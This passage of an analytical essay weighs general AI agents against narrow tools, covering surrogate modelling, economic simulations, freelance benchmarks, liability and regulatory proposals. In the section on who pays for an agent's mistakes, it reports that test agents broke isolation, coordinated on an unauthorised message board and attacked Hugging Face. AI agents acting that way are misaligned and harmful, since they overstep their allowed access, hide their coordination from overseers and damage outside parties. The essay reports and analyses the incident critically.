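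An agent also can't remove every part of F_s. It can replace an expert's time and avoid failed training runs, but the surrogate still needs data. In the wing study, nearly all the computing time went into simulations, so an agent that only trained the network better would save little of it.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *AutoSurrogate*, tested agents on underground carbon storage. Engineers who inject carbon dioxide into rock don't know exactly how easily fluid moves through it, so they need to simulate many possibilities. Four agents based on a language model received 1,000 finished simulations and built the surrogates in four stages:

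1. The first agent checks the data and decides how to prepare them.
2. The second picks a promising network design from a list of eight.
3. The third tunes and trains the network, and restarts with other settings or another design if training goes wrong.
4. The fourth writes a report of every decision.

Ordinary programs did all the numerical work. The table compares one run of the agents with the best of the eight designs under fixed settings. A score of 1 is perfect.

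| | Pressure (R²) | Carbon dioxide saturation (R²) | Time for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, one run | 0.9959 | 0.9532 | 2.1 hours |
| Best fixed design | 0.9972 | 0.9359 | 17.4 hours |

Liu and Wang put the time for training all eight designs on both tasks at 68.7 GPU-hours, but an engineer who already knew the best design would need only 17.4. They did not tune the fixed designs, so a careful expert might well have beaten the agents. Three conventional automatic tuning programs, which had the same number of trials as the agents, are a fairer comparison. The best scored 0.8915 on saturation. The language model's reasoning took just 2–5% of the total time.

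In *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications*, Liu, Abulawi and colleagues (2025) asked agents to predict critical heat flux, the point at which water stops cooling a reactor's fuel rods effectively. The agents produced a network from about 25,000 measurements. It beat the traditional lookup tables and was about as accurate as networks that human experts had carefully tuned. The agents used GPT-4.1 and o3, both now old models.

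Such work can be very cheap when data already exist and the network is small. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) describes one agent that designs models of how materials deform and a second that checks them for violations of physical laws. A complete run cost less than a dollar, and the checking agent added about 25 cents.

Agents can also write conventional simulators, which need no training data. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026), people reviewed the agents' work over several builds and turned what they learned into a guide. Agents using the guide then built the simulator six times without human help and got virtually the same results each time. Claude Sonnet 5 did as well as the more powerful Claude Opus 5. People and a strong model therefore need to produce the guide only once,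 and a cheaper model can then repeat the job.

Without such a guide, results are less reliable. *WorldSolver* (2026) asked agents to write programs that simulate physical events, such as the swinging balls of a Newton's cradle. The models submitted a program for 88–100% of tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 produced valid simulations for only about 80%, and the other models for 38–54%. Even fewer simulations met the benchmark's quality standard. A company that can't recognise a bad simulator would have to add the cost of checking to F_s.

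### When an agent uses somebody else's model

Mukashov, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic AI Assistant for Country-Level Economic Modeling*, compared an agent using a narrow model with human experts and with a language model alone. The narrow model is RIAPA, which the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) uses to study developing economies. It solves thousands of equations to find how prices, production and incomes would settle after a shock such as a drought or a new tax. The agent, RIAPA-AI, does the work around the model:

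1. A language model turns a question in plain English into numerical changes to the economic model's inputs, and the user confirms them.
2. The economic model runs as usual. The language model can't alter its equations.
3. The language model reads the results and writes a report of 10 to 12 pages, under instructions to use nothing else.

The researchers wrote 80 questions about Kenya's economy. Eight experienced modellers answered ten questions each, but the final comparison did not include all of their answers. Gemini 3 Pro answered without the economic model. Three senior economists graded the answers and had to agree on every score. The table gives the percentage of answers they considered ready for policy use.

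| | Correctness | Depth, including who wins and loses | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIAPA-AI | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Human modellers | 93.3% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 60.5% | 38.2% | 59.2% |

One question concerned a 20% fall in cereal productivity, as in a severe drought. Gemini estimated that national output would shrink by 1–2%, not far from the economic model's 0.83%. But Gemini predicted that rural households would suffer most, while in the economic model the urban poor did. Rural households in that model sell more crops than they buy, so higher food prices made up for part of their losses.

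RIAPA-AI took about two minutes per question, while the modellers took up to 75 minutes. Each simulation cost 2.5 cents, and the language model and cloud services cost up to 85 cents more, so the narrow model provided most of the accuracy for a small part of the running cost.

The gap between RIAPA-AI and the human modellers is weak evidence that the agent is better. The modellers made only four correctness errors in 60 answers, mostly by leaving out details, which Mukashov and colleagues attribute to fatigue from answering so many questions. The difference in error rates was not statistically significant. The test also measured whether the economic model was used faithfully, not whether its predictions for Kenya were correct. People still need to decide which scenarios are realistic.

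Gemini's low scores are more informative, but it received only a one-sentence question, with no data or software. A newer general model that could write and run its own economic simulation might do much better, but that simulation would itself be a narrow tool.

An agent like this can also increase the use of a narrow model, because officials with no training in economic modelling can query the model through the agent. IFPRI plans versions for 40 countries. More queries make it easier to recover the cost of building a specialised tool, so wider use of agents could increase demand for narrow models even if that cost stayed the same.

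Other agents divide the work in similar ways. In *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations* (2026), an agent can run quick, low-resolution calculations as often as it needs before requesting a compute-intensive simulation. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) gives an agent a surrogate that predicts the results of untried experiments and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The agent can accept, adjust or override the surrogate's suggestion for the next experiment.

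Sometimes the narrow tools hold the agent back. *Agentic Real2Sim* (2026) uses a general model to turn recordings of real scenes into physics simulations. The general model only coordinates specialised programs, such as those that judge depth and track objects. With every general model tested, fewer than half of the simulations reproduced the recorded events. GPT-5.4 cost about 31 times as much as Gemma, an open-weight model, for little benefit. Better specialised programs would probably help this system more than a better general model would.

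### Choosing the experiments

Building a good surrogate requires many small decisions about what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried out the experiments. Each run had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each task served as the standard.

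They scored each model by its compute multiplier:

multiplier = computation the expert needed for a given score / computation the model needed for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3, it would need about 17 hours of computation to match what the expert achieved with 40. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. If the skill carries over to surrogates, agents could reduce both the computation and the labour that go into F_s.

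These tasks suit AI systems because a program could score each attempt quickly and accurately. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts the model was compared with had seen their scores. Surrogate builders usually have a clear score, because they can compare predictions with held-out simulations.

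None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a newly invented component. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. But the experts' submissions had no new components either, and an engineer who needs a surrogate for one family of pumps rarely needs a new kind of network.

TasteVal also provides a small test of Ngo's case for merging services. Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it proposed experiments for a separate coding agent and 0.80 when it did both jobs, which is no real difference. Using two agents cost $190 per run, compared with $101 for one, partly because the two-agent setup included extra monitoring. In *rTaste* (2026), a team of agents likewise proposed no measurably better experiments, on average, than one agent using the same model. These results suggest that splitting a job among copies of one general model is often wasteful.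 They don't apply to giving that model a simulator, which adds an ability it lacks.

Agents are weaker at judging which questions deserve attention. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among people. *rTaste* cites an assessment that found no sign that four leading AI companies left research priorities or budgets to agents. Agents also still struggle with whole research projects. The best agent in *FrontierPhysics* (2026), again Claude Opus 5.5, had a pass rate of 27.4% on 56 physics research tasks.

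### The likely division of labour

Together with the cost model, these studies suggest that general agents will take over much of the work around narrow tools before they replace the tools. A person would choose the question and decide how accurate the answer must be. The agent would turn the question into inputs, find or build a suitable tool, run it and explain the results. The narrow tool would handle calculations that are numerous or must be exact, and the agent would answer rare or unusual queries itself. The use of general agents and narrow tools would then grow together.

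Ngo would be right that the overseer is a general model, and Drexler would be right that much of the computation happens in bounded services. Barnett's point about running costs would explain why the agent doesn't do everything itself.

Robotics is already a partial exception, because the best general models now rank above dedicated robot models overall. Specialised policies kept their lead in physical skills such as pouring, at least until October 2026. If general models overtook them in those skills too, at a similar speed and cost, the prediction would have failed in a field where it had seemed likely to hold.

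Repeating the RIAPA-AI study with a newer language model could also provide counter-evidence. If that model matched the economists' standard without running any economic simulation, narrow tools would be less necessary than the study suggests. Company records could also contradict the prediction by showing that agents built fewer specialised models, or sent them a smaller share of queries, as the agents became more capable. That would probably mean that running general models was getting cheaper faster than building specialised ones. And if people had to spend as long checking an agent's simulator as they would have spent writing it, F_s would hardly have fallen.

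## How strong is the economic pressure toward autonomous general agents?

An agent that leaves the calculations to narrow tools still takes over the work of the person who used to run those tools. Whether companies and governments want this depends largely on what they would gain. Sytsma (2025) estimated the gain for a whole economy in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for RAND, a US research organisation.

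Sytsma compares two imagined futures. In Tool World, AI systems are narrow and only assist people. In Agent World, they are general and work without supervision, and companies can run as many copies as their computers allow. Sytsma intends these as the extremes of what could happen, not as forecasts.

### How AI enters production and research

Both worlds start from the same economy in 2025 and follow the same projection of the US population. Output, Y, depends on physical capital K, the level of technology A and the amount of labour:

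Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × [A × (L + ω × L_AI)]^0.65

Here L is the number of human workers, L_AI is the number of agents, and ω is the number of people whose work one agent can do, which ranges from 1 to 10. If the agents did as much work as all the human workers, output would rise by 57% even with no change in capital or technology.

The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware there is and how many agents each unit supports. Society spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on hardware each year, while the price of hardware falls by 15% a year. From some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents per unit also rises as hardware gets cheaper, which represents agents helping to create more agents.

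Technology improves through research. The effective amount of research, R, is:

Tool World: R = (1 + ψ_t) × R_H

Agent World: R = R_H + ψ_a × R_AI

R_H and R_AI are the numbers of human and AI researchers. ψ_t is the boost that tools give a human researcher, which ranges from 10% to 90%, and ψ_a is the output of an AI researcher relative to a human one, which ranges from 1 to 20. In both worlds, new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, so steady progress takes more and more research. In Tool World this means training more people from a population that grows by less than 1% a year, while in Agent World it can mean buying more computers.

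Sytsma simulated both worlds 1,000 times up to 2045, drawing the uncertain values at random each time.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045 (Tool World = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and by 2.6 points at the median. Its economy was about 3.6 times as large on average, but a minority of explosive runs pulls that average up. At the median growth rates, it would be only about 1.65 times as large by 2045.

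### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap follows from how Sytsma defines the two worlds. Human population growth limits Tool World by definition, so Sytsma calls its slower growth unsurprising.

In the equations, tools also speed up research but don't directly help anyone who produces goods or services. A surrogate that lets an engineer test a wing in milliseconds therefore adds nothing to output unless it leads to new ideas. Each simulation also keeps the boost that tools give researchers fixed for 20 years, so tools never improve. These assumptions help explain why Tool World grows only 0.2 percentage points a year faster than an economy with no AI.

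The size of the gap depends mainly on how many agents a unit of hardware can support, how productive AI researchers are and how much society invests in hardware. Sytsma classes the first two as highly speculative, with no direct evidence, and the third as weakly grounded. The number of agents per unit of hardware varies a thousandfold between simulations.

Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the simulations, by about 0.1 points a year on average. In these cases, Agent World had little hardware and its agents were not very productive. The equations may contribute to this result, because they include the boost that human researchers get from tools only in Tool World, although a real economy with agents would still have those tools.

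Growth improved only marginally when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but the advantage in annual growth exceeded 15 points by 2045 when they made up over 90%. On these assumptions, most of the gain comes from replacing nearly all human researchers.

The two worlds also differ in both generality and autonomy. Neither includes a general model that works under a person's direction or a narrow agent such as a bidding bot, so the results can't show how much of the gain requires autonomy. If a general assistant let one scientist do the research of ten, ψ_t would be 9, ten times the highest value Sytsma tried.

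Sytsma also assumes that somebody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want, and that the transition to agents causes no costly unemployment or unrest. Another assumption is that agents can replace human workers perfectly, although studies of current AI that Sytsma cites suggest that people and AI work better together. Sytsma therefore treats the result as an upper bound on the economic benefits.

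### The price of restraint

Sytsma then calculated how much the other advantages of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be worth for a society to prefer it. Over the period to 2045, they would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the output of 2025, depending on how strongly the society dislikes risk. Sytsma considers this a fairly low threshold if agents could cause a catastrophe. Including growth after 2045 raises the threshold to between 2.4 and 7.7 times annual output.

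In Agent World, if agents become able to multiply one year sooner, the median gain is about 60% of a year's output, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 20% to 380%.

These sums describe the incentive for society as a whole, which differs from a company's. Much of the gain comes from new ideas that raise productivity everywhere, so the company that pays for the research collects only part of it. A company deciding whether to use an agent is more likely to ask whether the agent can do a particular job for less than a person can.

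### Agents as freelancers

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Professionals had taken a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200. Three reviewers compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it.

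In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic. Reviewers found that 36% of submissions were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, and one agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous version had scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%.

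This increase changes what a client should do. Suppose the client tries an agent first, checks the work and hires a freelancer if it isn't good enough. Let p be the agent's chance of success, H the freelancer's price, a the cost of running the agent and v the cost of checking. Trying the agent saves money on average when

p × H > a + v

| Agent's success rate | Most the client should spend on running and checking, $200 project | The same, $633 project (the average price) |
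|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $5 | $16 |
| 41.3% | $83 | $261 |

The reviewers took 11.4 minutes on average. At about $22 an hour, the average rate for these projects, this checking costs about $4. That would have used up most of the possible saving on a $200 project in 2025, but would use up about 5% of it with Fable 5.2.

The calculation assumes that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects. It probably also understates the cost of checking, because Mazeika and colleagues gave the reviewers a professional's finished work for comparison, which a real client wouldn't have.

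The index tests agents that are both general and autonomous, the combination that interests Sytsma. But it leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, as well as freelancers who use the same models as tools. An agent that matches an unaided designer may still do worse than a designer who uses the agent.

### What customers pay for

Sales figures show that demand for general models is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), which covers a securities filing. But the total doesn't separate the use of models as agents from their use as tools, and one programmer might do both, asking a model a single question in the morning and having it write a whole program in the afternoon.

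The clearest evidence of delegation is in software, where experienced Claude Code users let it work longer without approving each step. AI companies also delegate some of their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

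Leading a piece of work under supervision isn't the same as filling a researcher's job. Even if it were, 26% would be in the range where Sytsma found only marginal gains in growth. AI companies are also unusual customers, since they know the systems well and can often test results automatically. Their experience shows how quickly delegation can spread under good conditions, and other industries may take much longer.

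### Running and checking agents

An agent that works longer uses more computation. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, a fifth less than for the previous version. A client with $79 left after checking a $200 project could buy about two million output tokens, if input were free. That may be enough for a simple project, but Fable 5.2 can work for days and direct more than a thousand other agents. If a thousand agents each wrote 100,000 tokens, the output alone would cost $4,000, more than six times the average project price in the index.

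Anthropic itself recommends starting with its Opus 5.5 model for most everyday work. Running costs can also be a problem for the developer. Despite rapid growth, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

The cost of checking an agent's work depends on how predictable its failures are, as well as how often it fails. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper that the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote with others. It proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

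Suppose two agents each handle 90% of invoices correctly. One fails only on invoices in foreign currencies, so a company can send those to a person and leave the rest to the agent. The other fails at random, so somebody has to check every invoice. Although the agents are equally accurate, only the first saves much labour. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures on freelance projects occurred because agents could not check and correct their own work. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 does check its work, which would reduce the need for human checking if clients found they could trust the results.

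### Who pays for an agent's mistakes?

A mistake can also harm people who never bought the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

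California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The case could affect how much of the damage from such incidents developers expect to pay for.

Liability can have a large effect on a company's incentive to use an agent. Suppose an agent saves a company $50 per task but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 million of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $100 per task, so a company that always had to pay for it would not use the agent. If courts made the company pay only 40% of the time, its expected cost would be $40, and it would use the agent.

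Some developers are also choosing to limit autonomy. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This would make agents less useful for some jobs, so Microsoft presumably expects customers or regulators to value the added control. But Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it was published in September, and a revised version will guide development only from 2027. The draft is therefore weak evidence of what Microsoft will do if competitors sell less restricted agents.

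### Limiting the combination

The essay on tool AI that supplied the bidding bot and AlphaGo as examples is a chapter of a longer work by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Aguirre proposes four measures:

- **Reporting.** Developers would report the computation they use to train and run large models.
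- **Caps.** Governments would limit training to 10^27 operations and running to 10^20 operations per second, and adjust these limits over time.
- **Liability.** Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if nobody could prove that they had been careless. Executives could be personally liable in some cases. Developers could avoid this stricter rule by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.
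- **Licences.** The most capable systems would need safety guarantees before development could begin.

A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it would stay under existing rules. A highly capable general model that only answers questions would also avoid the stricter liability. The proposal therefore targets the combination of autonomy and generality in Agent World, but not the general tools that Sytsma's comparison omits.

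The boundary may be hard to maintain. Aguirre acknowledges that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. If a good text predictor needs only a little further training to become an agent, as Barak's argument implies, a customer could turn a passive model into an agent after buying it. The law would then have to specify whether the developer was still responsible. Such a rule would be especially hard to enforce for models that anyone can download.

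Competition is another difficulty. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that those who hand more control to AI will outcompete those who don't. An invented example shows how this can happen even when everyone would prefer restraint. Two companies each decide whether to release a powerful agent, and the table gives their profits.

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
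| **Company holds back** | 100 | 60 |
| **Company releases** | 140 | 80 |

The company earns more by releasing its agent, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both release and earn 80 each, although each would have earned 100 if both had held back. If the law made each company expect to pay 50 in damages after a release, releasing would earn 90 if the other held back and 30 if it also released, and both would hold back. Liability can therefore remove the pressure between companies that answer to the same courts. A foreign company that doesn't have to pay damages would still release its agent.

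Aguirre accepts that no company or country can easily stop alone, and says that at least the United States and China would each have to decide against building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. An agreement could then rely on the small number of companies that make advanced chips. Only ASML makes the machines needed to produce these chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of them. The chips could also have built-in controls that reveal their location or disable them if their licence isn't renewed.

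The proposed training cap of 10^27 operations already looks too high. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the cap would not have stopped them. Aguirre foresaw that more efficient training might require lower limits, but each reduction would apply to more companies and be harder to negotiate.

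Whether states would agree depends partly on what they think the winner of a race would get. Aguirre argues that superintelligence would take power from its makers instead of giving them more. In the example, suppose that releasing an agent alone brings 90 instead of 140 because the company may lose control of it. Holding back is then the better choice only if the rival also holds back. Two governments that both believed this could keep an agreement out of self-interest, as long as each could verify that the other was complying. If either still expected to gain 140, it would have a reason to cheat.

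### Better tools instead of fewer agents

Another response is to make tools good enough that fewer people want agents. Sytsma summarises the physicist Max Tegmark's argument that controllable tools could bring transformative advances in areas such as health care and climate without the dangers of unlimited general AI. Keep The Future Human makes a similar case, arguing that medicine already has millions of talented researchers and that better tools would help them achieve more. The essay admits that some cures would take longer without more powerful AI, and describes this as a real drawback.

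Keep The Future Human also proposes that autonomous systems come with numerical guarantees, like the failure rates that engineers calculate for other safety-critical equipment. Developers might be able to prove some properties mathematically, such as that a person can shut a program down. Such proofs are already possible for short programs and simple properties, and the essay predicts that AI will extend them to more complex ones.

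This approach could survive competition where mistakes are expensive, because a hospital or power company may pay extra for a guarantee. It is less likely to succeed where speed decides the winner, as in share trading.

Competition between states could help in some areas. Keep The Future Human suggests that the US government fund a large programme to develop secure and trustworthy AI, including tools that rewrite existing software to make it verifiably secure. A country benefits from making its power grid harder to attack whether or not its rivals do the same, so it doesn't need an agreement first. But it could also build agents, so better tools alone would not end a race.

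Some economists want to steer development toward "pro-worker" AI, which makes people more productive instead of replacing them, partly to preserve workers' bargaining power. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, points out that a fully automated economy could in principle share its output widely, but people whose work was no longer needed would depend on the decisions of whoever controlled the technology and would have little power to resist if those decisions changed. This gives workers a reason to seek protection while employers still need them.

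A government could encourage pro-worker AI by lowering taxes on employment, but the effect may be small where agents are already much cheaper than people. In the earlier comparison of a person and an agent, the agent's lower cost made it the better choice as long as it raised the chance of a mistake by less than 0.13 percentage points. If a tax cut reduced the cost of the person's time from $15 to $12, that limit would fall to 0.10 points, so the policy would change the choice only when the agent's added risk was between 0.10 and 0.13 points.

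Pro-worker AI is more likely to succeed where a person with a tool does better work than an agent alone, because companies then have their own reason to buy the tool. It also faces less foreign competition in services that people have to provide in person, such as nursing, than in work that companies can buy online from abroad.

### Is slow adoption normal?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that pressure to adopt AI will transform the economy quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their joint work, Narayanan separates four stages: new capabilities, useful products, early adoption, and adaptation by people and organisations. Progress in the first stage doesn't guarantee progress in the others. A model that completes 41.3% of test projects still has to become a product that clients trust, and clients have to change how they order and check work.

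The newsletter AI as Normal Technology gave examples of slow adoption in September 2025. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. The share of US doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% to 12% in a year. Air traffic control still relied on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. The bottleneck in such fields is often regulation or organisation, which a more capable model doesn't remove, so, as in Amdahl's law, the parts that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain.

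These figures describe use before the large improvements of 2026, so current use may be much higher. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow even when capabilities improve quickly, so a higher score on the Remote Labor Index doesn't refute their view. Faster adoption in heavily regulated fields would be better evidence against it.

Adoption can stay slow despite competition when the same rules bind every company. One hospital can't gain an advantage by letting an agent prescribe drugs if no hospital may do so. In less regulated work, competition can push everyone to adopt AI even when society gains little. AI as Normal Technology mentions legal services and scientific research as fields where productivity gains can feed an arms race. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit use agents to produce ten times as many documents, neither is better off, but a side that stopped alone would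 be at a disadvantage. The pressure to use agents can therefore be strong even where using them doesn't produce the growth that Sytsma models.

Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that it is harder than that, since a leading developer failed to keep its agents isolated during a test. They acknowledge that their whole argument is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads suggests that it is now closer, although people still supervise the work.

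*AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a different objection, that AI's effects could arrive gradually and still be unlike those of any earlier technology. It concludes that the United States and its allies must keep control of the technology's direction. Other governments could use the same reasoning to justify their own programmes, which would make them less willing to accept limits on agents, even if companies and their customers were in no hurry to adopt agents.
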